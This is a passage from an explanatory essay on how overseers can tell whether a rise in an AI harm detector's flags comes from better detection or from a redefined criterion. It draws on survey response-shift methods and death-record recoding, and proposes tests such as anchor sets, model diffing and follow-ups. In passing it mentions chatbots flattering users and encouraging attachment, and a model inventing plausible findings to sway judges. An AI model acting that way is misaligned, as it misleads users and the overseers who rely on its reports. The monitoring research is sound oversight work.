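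The people who rate conversations may have changed too. As Claude improves, fewer people have reason to complain about basic mistakes. Suppose users rated 1,000 conversations in 2024, of which 500 were complaints about such mistakes and 20 showed potential for disempowerment. If the complaints fall to 200 the next year and everything else stays the same, the share of rated conversations that show this potential rises from 2% (20 of 1,000) to 2.9% (20 of 700).

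Conversations about riskier subjects became more common, but this explains at most part of the trend, because the rates also rose within those subjects. New versions of Claude may have contributed, since the increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. They do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

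Even a fixed classifier can make different mistakes on different material. For example, it might recognize flattery more easily in the style of newer models than older ones. Human ratings of conversations from the start and end of the period would help check for this. They would not show whether the definition was right, because a classifier can apply a mistaken definition consistently.

Users' opinions do not settle that either. They gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and most of those who had actually adopted distorted beliefs seemed to keep them. Like the clerk who wrongly thinks his colleagues like him, such a user may be content and still be worse off, depending on one's theory of well-being. An overseer who used approval ratings to check a harm detector would therefore be implicitly choosing such a theory.

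### Comparing chat histories with a questionnaire

Researchers can avoid judging harm from text alone by asking the people who wrote it how they are. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 766 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who donated their ChatGPT histories, a total of 187,093 conversations. The participants also completed the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about depression symptoms in the previous two weeks, and 195 of them scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

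On average, these people used ChatGPT differently from the other 571:

| Share of conversations | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| About loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

These differences between groups are large but of little use for judging an individual. Even among people with more symptoms, 94% of conversations were about something other than mental health. The group with fewer symptoms was much bigger, so if everyone had the same number of conversations, it would account for about 61% of those about mental health. A system that counted every such conversation as a sign of depression would then be wrong more than half the time.

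Sehgal and colleagues tested whether a program could tell from people's language if their symptom score was 10 or more. Their best program had an AUROC of 0.591, which means it ranks a random person from the higher-scoring group above a random person from the lower-scoring group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its standard setting, it flagged 48.7% of the people who scored 10 or more, and 34.1% of the people it flagged had scores in that range.

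If those rates applied to all 766 participants, the program would flag about 280 people, of whom 95 had a score of 10 or more. It would miss the other 100 people with such a score. About 25% of all participants scored that high, so being flagged raised the chance only to about 34%. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the program for screening.

The result limits what an overseer can expect to learn from text, but a modern language model that read whole conversations might do better than the program, which relied on simple features such as how often someone used words from certain categories. The questionnaire and the histories also cover different periods, since half the participants had used ChatGPT in at least 13 different months. Restricting the comparison to the 90 days before the survey slightly widened the gap in mental health conversations, to 3.2% against 6.5%. An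 AI labeled topics such as loneliness, and Sehgal and colleagues did not validate its labels.

This design helps distinguish better detection from redefinition because the questionnaire's threshold does not depend on the AI. Suppose an updated AI identified 150 of the 195 people with high scores instead of 95, while flagging no more of the other 571. It would have become better at detecting symptoms of depression, regardless of how it now defined "harm". If it flagged more people in both groups, the update might only have lowered its threshold for flagging.

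A depression questionnaire covers only part of what "harm" means. Someone whom Claude had talked into a false belief might score zero on the PHQ-8, and an AI that correctly identified that person as harmed would appear to be wrong. Checking an AI against the questionnaire therefore works best when the AI is meant to detect only what the questionnaire measures.

### Counting what the AI does

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose counting AI behaviors that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than assessing users. They argue that psychological harm depends too much on a person's circumstances, and may develop too slowly, for anyone to identify it from a single reply.

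The Microsoft researchers chose eight such behaviours. In four of them, the AI presents itself as human by claiming consciousness, life experience, a body or emotions. In the others, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps someone violate another person's privacy. The researchers define these behaviours narrowly, so "I miss you" counts as claiming an emotion but "I'm happy to help" counts as politeness.

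Akpinar and colleagues fixed the definitions before they built any detectors, so improving a detector could not expand the list of definitions unnoticed. The detectors assess only the AI's replies, so a better understanding of users' minds could not raise the number of detections either. If that number rises, either the AI is behaving differently or the detector is classifying its replies differently.

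The reading alone can make a large difference. The researchers applied four detectors to 10,066 replies from WildChat and 6,237 from DelusionEval, a collection of conversations linked to delusions. The *cascade* in this table first uses a simple classifier to pick out suspicious replies, then asks a language model to confirm them:

| Detector | WildChat replies flagged | DelusionEval replies flagged |
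|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Small neural network | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| Cascade | 1.5% | 14.9% |

The WildChat figures for the last two detectors may be swapped. The cascade flags a reply only when the language model agrees, so it should not flag almost four times as many replies as the language model alone. Either way, the share of flagged replies ranged from 0.4% to 3.8% across detectors using the same written definitions, a more than ninefold difference. McBain and colleagues got a 23-fold difference by changing the definition and keeping the same classifier.

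False alarms explain some of the gap. Human reviewers checked replies from a small public part of DelusionEval and confirmed about 66% of the simple classifier's flags and 97% of the cascade's. But they checked only replies that at least one detector had flagged, so nobody knows how many cases all four detectors missed.

Another disagreement was about what the definitions meant. In conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the language model flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Most of these replies contained stage directions like those used in role-play, such as a hug described between asterisks. Akpinar and colleagues had left role-play out of their training examples, and they do not know whether the language model was right to flag these replies. The definition, although written in advance, did not settle whether a chatbot that describes hugging a user is claiming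 to have a body.

Counting behaviours also does not show whether they harm anyone. Akpinar and colleagues say that counting the eight behaviours reliably would not show that they are the right ones to count. An AI could avoid all eight and still give a grieving man callous advice. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, tested 14 behaviours in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis, but it too measured chatbots' behaviour rather than its effects on people.

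Akpinar and colleagues want future studies to link the behaviours to independent measurements of people's outcomes. A first attempt could use donated histories like those Sehgal and colleagues collected, if participants answered the questionnaire again some months later. Researchers could then see whether people whose chatbot had encouraged attachment became more depressed than similar people whose chatbot had not. If participants answered only once, researchers could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour had made people unhappy or whether unhappy people had prompted that behaviour.

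## How survey research and official statistics separate the two

Asking people the same questions months apart measures change only if they understand the questions the same way both times. Survey researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and statistical agencies face a version of it whenever they revise a classification or a questionnaire.

### Three kinds of change in a rating

Suppose Ruth, a bus driver, takes a six-week course on managing stress. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates her stress as 4 before the course and 6 after it. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager, who studied change in organizations, distinguished three kinds of change that could explain such a difference. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) quotes their definitions.

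*Alpha change* is real change. Ruth's route has become more stressful, and she still uses the scale as she did before. *Beta change* is recalibration of the scale. The course has shown Ruth what being relaxed feels like, so she now gives a 6 to a state she used to call a 4. *Gamma change* is reconceptualization. Ruth used to use "stress" to mean feeling rushed, and now she also uses it for headaches and bad sleep.

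Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson warn in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (1980) that gamma change, a change in people's understanding of what they are rating, makes it virtually meaningless to compare their ratings from before and after a course. The exception is a course meant to change that understanding, such as one that trains a company's managers to mean the same thing by "peer leadership" before they assess their staff on it.

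Beta and gamma change are both forms of redefinition. The scheme has no separate category for better detection, but the course could also have taught Ruth to notice a clenched jaw she has had for years. If her idea of stress always included that kind of tension, her rating of 4 was too low by her own standard. Methods that separate real change from everything else may therefore still fail to separate better detection from redefinition.

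### Rating the past a second time

In 1979 the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues reported that people who had attended a programme meant to make them less dogmatic rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they described the programme in interviews as beneficial. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021), Howard's team suspected that the participants' internal standards had changed, and called this a *response shift*.

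Their remedy was the "then" rating. After the course, Ruth rates her current stress and immediately afterwards rates again how stressed she was before it. Suppose she now puts her earlier stress at 7. The change in her ratings then splits into two parts:

after − before = (after − then) + (then − before)

6 − 4 = (6 − 7) + (7 − 4)

The first part, −1, is the estimate of real change, and the second, +3, is the estimate of recalibration. By these estimates, the course lowered Ruth's stress by one point, although her ratings rose by two.

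The method assumes that Ruth applies the same standard to both ratings she makes that day, and that she remembers her earlier state accurately. Some evidence supports the method. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found that change calculated from "then" ratings agreed better with an objective measure than change calculated from ordinary ratings.

Interviews with patients are less encouraging. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 people with cancer to think aloud as they answered seven questions about their quality of life. The patients answered before radiotherapy and again on its last day, when they also re-rated how they had been before treatment (the "then" answers). Their standard of comparison differed in 83 cases between the "after" and "then" answers, which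 they gave in the same interview, but in only 70 between the "before" and "after" answers, which they gave about six weeks apart.

Memory was unreliable too. Only 60 of 162 "then" answers covered the same period as the original answer and described it in a similar way. One woman first said she had worried "very much", thinking of the weeks before her diagnosis. Her "then" answer was "a little", but she was now thinking of the weeks after it.

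The researchers' strict criteria probably exaggerate the problem. They counted a woman as having changed her standard if she judged her earlier life against her present one, although they concede that a "then" rating may require exactly this comparison.

Ruth might also assume that six weeks of training must have helped, and infer that she used to be worse. This bias looks small in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, a study of medical students. Those who could see their "then" and "after" ratings side by side rated their former ability slightly lower than those who could not, but the two groups' estimated improvement differed by only 1.4%. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989) found among hospital employees that answering the first questionnaire can also influence later ratings.

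*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, acknowledges that no valid method yet separates recalibration from faulty memory. The researchers disregarded any shift smaller than a tenth of the scale, which excludes small recall errors but also small changes in patients' standards. Even if Ruth's memory were perfect, her 7 would be ambiguous, because she may now recognize tension she had overlooked or may now call ordinary tension severe.

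### Testing whether the questions still fit together

The Dutch psychometrician Frans Oort developed a statistical test that does not rely on memory. It needs many people and several related questions. Suppose 300 people on Ruth's course rate their tension, irritability and poor sleep before and after it. The model for each question is:

answer = intercept + loading × stress + residual

Researchers do not observe stress directly, so a computer program estimates it from how the answers vary together. The *loading* is how much the answer rises with each additional point of stress, the *intercept* is the expected answer from someone with no stress, and the *residual* is the part of the answer that stress does not explain. If these properties of the questions are the same on both occasions, the questionnaire has *measurement invariance*, and researchers can compare the answers directly.

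If they differ, Oort reads each difference as a particular kind of shift. His scheme includes *reprioritization*, a change in how much each part of a concept matters, which Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz had added to the other kinds in 1999. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, explain the readings, which would apply to the question about sleep as follows:

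| Change in the sleep question | Oort's reading | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | uniform recalibration | people at every level of stress rate their sleep a point worse |
| Spread of the residuals | non-uniform recalibration | some parts of the scale stretch or shrink |
| Size of the loading | reprioritization | bad sleep becomes a stronger sign of stress |
| Loading goes from zero to a positive number | reconceptualization | bad sleep becomes a sign of stress for the first time |

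Suppose that before the course, the sleep question has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.5. With average stress at 6, the average answer is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. After the course, the average answer is 6. If the answers about tension and irritability have not changed, the program will estimate that stress is still 6 and that the intercept for sleep has risen to 3. If those answers have risen correspondingly, it will estimate that stress has risen to 8.

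The test therefore works only if most of the questions keep their meaning. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, list this among the test's assumptions, along with most people shifting in the same direction. A course that taught everyone to take every sign of stress more seriously would violate the first assumption, because all three intercepts would rise together and the test would wrongly report a real increase in stress. If half the group became stricter and half more lenient, the shifts could cancel out and the test might not detect them.

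An intercept can also change when people's standards have not. Sébille and colleagues describe patients who rate their most acute pain lower than before, though their pain in general has hardly changed. They may have adapted to the acute pain, or they may have taken painkillers that work only on that kind of pain. Ruth's course could have a similar effect if the instructor handed out earplugs, because people would then sleep better at the same level of stress.

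The model also assumes that stress causes the answers. That is reasonable for questions about tension and sleep, but less so for a questionnaire about debts, divorce and overtime, which make up a person's burden rather than result from it. Many inventories of harm are of this second kind. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* proposes a different test for them, which covers reprioritization and reconceptualization but has no equivalent of Oort's test for recalibration.

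Different methods can give different results for the same people. Schmitt and colleagues had 110 students evaluate a course twice. The second evaluation came just before the first exam for 61 students and just after it for the other 49. One method, which also asked the students to rate an ideal course, found little change of any kind. The "then" ratings suggested that students had recalibrated how they rated the course's interest, and that those who had not yet taken the exam had recalibrated more, although the exam was supposed to cause the recalibration.

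Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies and found that "then" ratings detected recalibration in 39.2% of the comparisons that used them, while tests like Oort's detected it in 16.4%. Faulty memory could explain this gap, but so could differences between the patients and questionnaires in the two sets of studies. Typical recalibration effects were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation on Ruth's course were 2 points, an effect of that size would be about half a point, enough to hide a modest benefit.

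### Rating people who do not change

*Anchoring vignettes* give researchers a reference point that does not depend on the respondent's own circumstances. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues had people rate hypothetical individuals on the same scale they used for themselves. Everyone rates the same cases, as with McGrath and Haslam's descriptions of possible harms, so differences in the ratings show that people use the scale differently.

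King and colleagues wanted to compare different people, but researchers can also give one person the same vignette twice. Suppose it reads: "Tom wakes most nights worrying about work and has twice shouted at his children this week." Ruth rates Tom's stress as 5 before the course and 7 after it. The description has not changed, so she is using higher numbers for the same facts. A simple correction is to record whether she rates herself above or below Tom. She rated herself one point below him both times, so her own rise from 4 to 6 is no evidence that she has become more stressed.

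This correction assumes that Ruth judges Tom by the same standard as herself, but she may not if she thinks a good driver should be able to cope. Sébille and colleagues add that ratings can change for irrelevant reasons when a vignette describes something outside the respondent's experience.

Bedeian and colleagues had earlier proposed using people's ratings of an ideal state as the fixed point instead. If Ruth's ideal score rises by one point across the questions, they would add a point to her earlier ratings before comparing them with her later ones. But the course may have convinced Ruth that a little pressure keeps her alert on the road. She would then want more stress than before, and the correction would treat her new preference as a change in the scale.

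Vignettes are most useful here alongside the "then" rating, because a vignette states the person's symptoms and leaves little to detect. Suppose Ruth gives Tom, the person in the vignette, a 5 both times but raises her rating of her own earlier stress from 4 to 7. Her standard seems steady, so she has probably noticed something about herself, unless she misremembers. If her rating of Tom had also risen, at least part of the increase in her own rating would come from a changed standard.

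### When adaptation is real

*Abandoning the language of “response shift”* (2010) proposes dropping the term because it covers both measurement errors, such as recalibration, and real causes of change in quality of life, such as adaptation. It recommends discussing the two separately. Suppose Ruth's route stays as busy as ever, but her rating falls from 6 to 4 over the following year. If she is as tense as before but now compares herself with a colleague who had a breakdown, researchers should correct the 4 back to a 6. If she has grown used to the traffic and feels calmer, the 4 is accurate, and correcting it would erase a real improvement.

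Vanier and colleagues keep the term "response shift" but limit it to cases where a change in the thing measured does not fully explain the change in people's scores. If adaptation makes Ruth calmer, that is a real change, and adaptation causes a response shift only if it also changes how she answers the question.

This answers the objection in principle, but applying the definition requires an estimate of Ruth's actual stress that does not depend on her rating. Oort's test provides one only if the other questions have held steady. Researchers must also agree on whether the questionnaire should measure how Ruth feels or how good her working conditions are, and their answer depends partly on their theory of well-being.

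### Coding the same deaths twice

Statistical agencies have an easier task when they work from documents, which do not adapt or forget. In 1999 the United States began to classify causes of death by the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) instead of the ninth. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics took death records from 1996, which it had already coded under the ninth revision, and coded them again under the tenth. The result for each cause is a *comparability ratio*:

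comparability ratio = deaths from the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths from the cause under ICD-9

For Alzheimer's disease the ratio was about 1.55, so the new rules attributed 155 deaths to it for every 100 under the old ones. Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's rose 96%, from about 22,700 in 1998 to about 44,500 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 1.55 gives an estimate of about 35,200 deaths under the new rules, and the rise from that estimate to the 1999 figure was only about 26%. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was about 0.70, largely because the new rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia would therefore have fallen by about 30% even if the same people had died in the same way.

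The remaining 26% for Alzheimer's is not necessarily a real increase. Double coding measures only the effect of the change in the official rules. Coders start from what a doctor wrote on the death certificate, so double coding cannot show whether doctors have become better at recognizing the disease or more willing to name it. Researchers who divided up the rise in autism diagnoses had no second coding for most of their records.

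A ratio near 1 can also be misleading. If the new rules remove 20 of a category's 100 deaths and add 20 others, the ratio is exactly 1, although a fifth of the cases are different. Checking whether a category has kept its meaning requires knowing which records moved as well as how many.

### Better questions about crime

A revised questionnaire is harder to assess, because answering one version can affect how a person answers the other. The main American survey of crime victims asks people in a large sample of households about crimes they have experienced, including those they didn't report to the police. Critics had long suspected that it missed many attacks, especially by people the victim knew. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics introduced a redesigned questionnaire in 1992, it gave the new version to about half the sample and the old one to the other half.

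Both halves represented the same population over the same period, so a rise in crime could not explain a difference between them. The Bureau found that the new questionnaire's estimate of assaults was about 57% higher than the old one's. The estimate for rape was more than twice as high, while the estimates for robbery did not clearly differ.

Much of this looks like better detection. The new questions gave people more reminders, such as possible locations and weapons, and prompted them to think about offenders they knew. A man whose brother-in-law had punched him was a victim of assault under either version, but he might not have recalled the incident when asked the old questions.

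But the survey's scope changed at the same time. Interviewers now asked directly about rape and other unwanted sexual acts, whereas the old questionnaire had relied on a general question about attacks. The new survey also counted sexual assaults other than rape, which the old one had not measured as a category.

The new survey also changed the rule for counting repeated incidents. When a victim could not describe similar incidents separately, the old survey treated three or more of them as a series and left them out of its main annual totals. The new survey raised the minimum to six. A woman whose partner had hit her four times could therefore add four assaults to the total instead of none, even if she remembered the same events and the survey defined assault the same way.

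The 57% is the combined effect of all these changes on assaults. Splitting the sample separated the effect of the new method from any change in crime, but it could not separate the effect of better reminders from that of wider scope. A third group, interviewed with the new reminders but the old definitions and counting rule, would have helped to separate them. So would applying the old rules to the incidents that the new interviews uncovered. Incidents that qualified under the old rules would be ones the old questions had missed, and the rest would come from redefinition.

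All these methods need the same cases, or random samples from the same population, to be judged in both the old way and the new way. Death records meet this requirement almost perfectly, and split samples meet it on average. Ratings of one's own life meet it least well, because Ruth cannot return to her old standard once the course has changed it. Her memory, her answers to other questions and a fixed description of Tom are substitutes for a judgment she can no longer make. The description works only if she rated Tom before the course began, just as the Bureau had to keep using the old questionnaire alongside the new one to measure the difference.

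## Tests an overseer could run on an AI's harm judgments

A company can save an AI model and run it again years later, whereas a person who has adopted a new standard cannot go back to the old one. An overseer can therefore run the same conversations through last year's model and the current one, much as American statisticians coded the same death records twice. The model and its criterion may both have changed, so the overseer should also vary them one at a time.

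### Changing the model and the criterion separately

Suppose a company has 10,000 stored conversations, last year's model and last year's written criterion for harm. It has since replaced both the model and the criterion. These invented figures show how many of the conversations each combination flags because the user seems to be harmed:

| | Old criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 500 |
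| New model | 360 | 900 |

The updated system flags 700 more conversations than last year's. If the company changes the model first, the count rises from 200 to 360, so better detection explains 160 of the increase and the new criterion explains 540. If it changes the criterion first, the count rises from 200 to 500, so the criterion explains 300 and better detection explains 400. Both calculations are correct, and averaging them gives 280 for better detection and 420 for the criterion.

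The order matters because the two changes interact. In the simplest case, 160 of the extra flags need only the new model, 300 need only the new criterion and 240 need both. One of those 240 conversations might come from a man who jokes about eating dinner alone. The old model classifies this as only a joke. The new model detects his loneliness, but the old criterion doesn't count loneliness as harm, so flagging the conversation requires both changes. The average divides these cases equally between the two changes.

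With ratios, it doesn't matter whether the change of model or the change of criterion is counted first. The new model flags 1.8 times as many conversations as the old one under either criterion, and either model flags 2.5 times as many under the new criterion as under the old. We would expect this if the new model finds a larger share of the people who meet either criterion. If the new model had flagged three times as many conversations as the old one under the new criterion, its advantage would have been greatest for the newly included kinds of harm. All four counts can contain false alarms, so people should check a sample of the flags from each combination of model and criterion.

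The new model's 360 flags under last year's criterion are the hardest to trust. The model has to apply that criterion as its writers meant it, but language models partly rely on definitions they learned in training. If the criterion refers to "serious distress" and the new model has learned a wider idea of "serious", some of the 160 extra flags come from redefinition. The old model can also misapply the new criterion, but the people who wrote that criterion are probably still available to correct its mistakes. If nobody wrote down last year's criterion, the company can only give the new model examples of past verdicts.

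*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) recommends comparing a model's own explanation of a concept with the intended definition before using the model at scale. It also suggests trying several plausible wordings. If small changes to the old criterion move the count from 360 to anywhere between 250 and 450, the overseer should not rely heavily on the 160.

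Two versions of a model can apply considerably different standards even when the written criterion stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score machine learning research proposals under identical instructions. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments addressed the details of each one.

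### Giving the new findings to other judges

An overseer can use the new model's findings without relying on its verdicts. For each of the 160 extra conversations, the new model describes what the person feels and wants and what is likely to happen to them, and quotes the evidence. It must not use words such as "harmed" or "cruel". Human judges, or the old model, then apply the old criterion, first without the findings and then with them. If the findings change their verdict, the new model has probably detected something they missed. If they accept the findings but still see no harm, the new model has probably changed the criterion.

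Zhang and Yang tried something similar with the Qwen and Gemma models. They gave the old and new versions the same list of facts about each proposal, which should have closed the gap between their scores if the newer version differed only in knowing more. The gap changed by 0.06 standard deviations, which may be chance, and they could rule out an effect of 0.143 or more. This suggests the versions turned the same facts into different scores. But an AI had compiled the lists, and they covered only about 5% of the risks that human reviewers had identified, so the versions may still have differed over the facts that mattered.

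The experiment also shows how this test can mislead. Lists of irrelevant facts changed the scores too, and a defect report copied from a different proposal lowered the scores of sound proposals. Judges may also change their verdict because a psychological report looks authoritative. An overseer could check for this by giving some judges a report of the same length and tone about somebody else.

Suppose the judges agree with 20 of the 160 flags after reading only the conversation, with 40 after reading an irrelevant report and with 120 after reading the real findings. The old model probably missed something fairly obvious in the first 20. Another 20 verdicts may have changed only because the judges were given a report, which leaves 80 that depend on the content of the findings. The remaining 40 flags look like redefinition, unless the judges failed to understand the findings.

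The 80 count as better detection only if the findings are true. A new model that invents a plausible childhood trauma for every user could persuade the judges just as well. Human judges may also revise their criteria as they grade, so the overseer should show them some earlier cases again. The old model will not drift this way if it judges each case in a separate session, but it may be unable to use a subtle finding.

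### Following up the people flagged

Later outcomes provide a check that does not depend on anyone's reading of the conversation. Some months later, the company can contact three groups: people both versions flagged, people only the new version flagged, and similar people neither version flagged. Interviewers who don't know which group a person belongs to ask everyone the same questions about their well-being, whether they regret what they did, and whether they wish someone had stepped in.

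Suppose 40% of the people flagged by both versions have low well-being three months later, compared with 15% of those flagged by neither. If the figure for the newly flagged group is 38%, the new version has probably found more people of the kind the old one was meant to find. If it is 16%, the new flags are either false alarms or due to a wider criterion. A figure of 27% is harder to interpret because the group could be a mixture of badly harmed and unharmed people, or mostly people with milder troubles. The full range of their answers would help distinguish these two cases.

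The groups need to be large. With 100 people in each group, a difference between 40% and 30% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

Helping the flagged people can hide what would have happened to them without help. Giving all three groups the same access to help would make the comparison fairer, though people in urgent danger still need help at once. The company should also interview people before telling them that an AI flagged them as harmed.

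Regret is a poor test for some harms, since someone a chatbot has talked into a false belief may be grateful for the conversation. Similarly, if last year's criterion for harm covered fraud that victims never discover, a mood questionnaire will miss many of the people that criterion was meant to protect.

### Looking for withdrawn verdicts

If an updated system flags 900 cases instead of 200, it may have kept 170 of the original flags, withdrawn 30 and added 730. The net rise of 700 does not show the withdrawals, so the overseer should list the cases that moved in each direction.

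Lowering the threshold for calling something harmful can only add to the cases a model flags. If the model stops flagging some cases, that is evidence that something else has changed. It may be drawing finer distinctions, which can be expected to remove some flags, as in the formal model, or it may be using a new criterion for harm. Even if no flags are removed, detection may have improved, because a model that has only become better at recognizing hidden despair would add flags without removing any.

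People should read the withdrawn cases, which the old model flagged and the new one does not. If a woman wrote "I'm dead" under a funny video and the new model recognizes the joke, it has corrected an error under the old criterion. But if a user says he is frightened of his manager, and the new model understands this but treats fear at work as normal, it has redefined harm more narrowly. The large rise in the total would have hidden that change.

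Some verdicts will change by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Zhang and Yang therefore scored every proposal twice with each version and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement between two runs of the same version was between 0.68 and 0.82, except for the older Mistral model, where it was 0.34. Agreement between old and new versions was 0.61 for Qwen, 0.51 for Gemma and 0.18 for Mistral. An overseer who skipped the repeat runs would mistake some of this randomness for an effect of the update.

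An average can hide changes in both directions, as it did with the Gemma models. The newer version was stricter than the older one by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, which could be chance. But it was stricter by 0.80 on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated highest. It was also much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones on a separate set of test cases. Zhang and Yang classify the difference between the versions as a change in how the model ranks proposals. It also looks like better detection of flaws, so a large reordering does not show that a model has adopted a worse standard.

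### Comparing the models' internals

The overseer can also examine the models themselves. As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers look for patterns in these, often called *features*, that correspond to ideas such as loneliness. If they could identify the features for a person's situation and for harm in both models, the comparison would show where the change lies:

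| Difference between the models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the new model represents the person's exclusion | better detection |
| Both represent it, but only the new model links it to harm | redefinition |
| Both link it to harm, but only the new model reports it | greater readiness to report |

There is some evidence that the last row describes a real possibility. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three chat models represented whether a request was harmful separately from whether to refuse it. But the paper studied harmful requests, not harm to the people making them.

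*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a method for finding features that only one of two models has. A *crosscoder* is a program that learns one list of features and uses it to reconstruct both models' activations. Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour features that the models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the list for each model. The features in each reserved part could help to reconstruct only that model's activations.

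In an artificial test with known answers, the researchers' version found more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually raised more false alarms. On real models, it found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen for agreement with the Chinese government's positions and one in Meta's Llama for claims of American superiority. Strengthening these features changed the models' answers accordingly. An overseer could likewise strengthen a feature for exclusion to see whether it affects the model's verdict on harm. Nobody seems to have used the method on concepts of harm to people.

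A search for new features could miss a redefinition. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites studies in which further training mostly adjusts a model's existing mechanisms instead of adding new ones. If an update only strengthens the link between a model's features for exclusion and harm, the old and new models will both have those features, so a list of features unique to the new model will not include the change.

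A study of social media posts about self-harm suggests that even finding a model's concept of harm is difficult. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained simple classifiers called *probes* on the activations of four small models. Most of the probes' false alarms were posts that used crisis vocabulary without expressing the writer's own distress, such as posts by mental health campaigners. The probes also missed posts that expressed self-harm figuratively. An overseer using such a probe could conclude that two models have the same concept of harm when they only recognize the same words.

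The study also measured the direction in each model's activations that best separated the average self-harm post from the average other post. This direction changed greatly between the early and late layers of the same network. An overseer who compared an early layer of one version with a late layer of another could therefore mistake a difference between layers for a change in the model's concept of harm. Gemma was the most accurate of the four models on one dataset but had the weakest separation along this direction, perhaps because it spreads the information across many directions. Weaker separation in a new model therefore does not prove that its concept of harm has become vaguer.

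### Watching for changes between updates

In the tests so far, the overseer knew when the model changed and gave both versions the same conversations. In daily use, the conversations keep changing, and a provider may alter a hosted model without announcing it. Machine-learning researchers distinguish two kinds of change in incoming data. If *x* is a text and *y* is the correct verdict on it, *virtual drift* is a change in P(*x*), how common different texts are, while the correct verdict for each text stays the same. *Real drift* is a change in P(*y* | *x*), so the same text calls for a different verdict.

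An increase in messages about exams in May is virtual drift. If teenagers start using a harmless phrase as code for self-harm, that is real drift, because the phrase now needs a different response. A company that redefines harm also causes real drift. Better detection is neither, because the texts and the correct verdicts stay the same while the model gets more of them right. But someone who sees only the model's output sees the same text get a new verdict whether detection has improved or harm has been redefined, so a drift alarm alone cannot distinguish the two.

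An *anchor set*, a fixed collection of cases that people have already judged, at least shows whether the AI judge has changed. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current judge regularly rescores such cases alongside its ordinary work. The cases and their human labels never change, so a shift in new conversations cannot affect the results. If reports of harm rise while verdicts on the anchors stay steady, the more likely cause is a change in the people observed or in what they write.

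Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers in which one version of Google's Gemini replaced another as judge after the 300th. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 trials. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4. When the judge stayed the same, the 200-anchor setup raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 trials. The common practice of repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new result raised false alarms in 75% of those trials, because a test with a small chance of error will often go wrong when run hundreds of times.

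Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In trials where Li deliberately made the judge stricter, the smaller set registered the change so late that the method wrongly identified the chatbot as the cause in 48 of 60 cases. An overseer of harm judgments could similarly conclude that people's lives had become worse when the AI had only become quicker to call them harmed.

When the verdicts on the anchors change, the overseer still has to find out why. As in the missing experiment on AI judges, it would help to include two versions of each case, one that states the person's feelings and wishes and one that leaves the judge to infer them.

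Anchors can understate or overstate the size of a shift. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on a larger set of proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates may depend on which model produced the text it assesses. An overseer who measured those rates on conversations with one chatbot should therefore measure them again when the chatbot changes.

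A single measure of change can also miss what matters. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, used several monitors to check a classifier of toxic comments, including one for the overall wording, one for attacks on people's identity and one for toxic comments that the classifier missed. They trained the classifier on older comments from news sites and tested it on comments from 2017:

| Monitor | Change | Alarm threshold | Alarm |
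|---|---|---|---|
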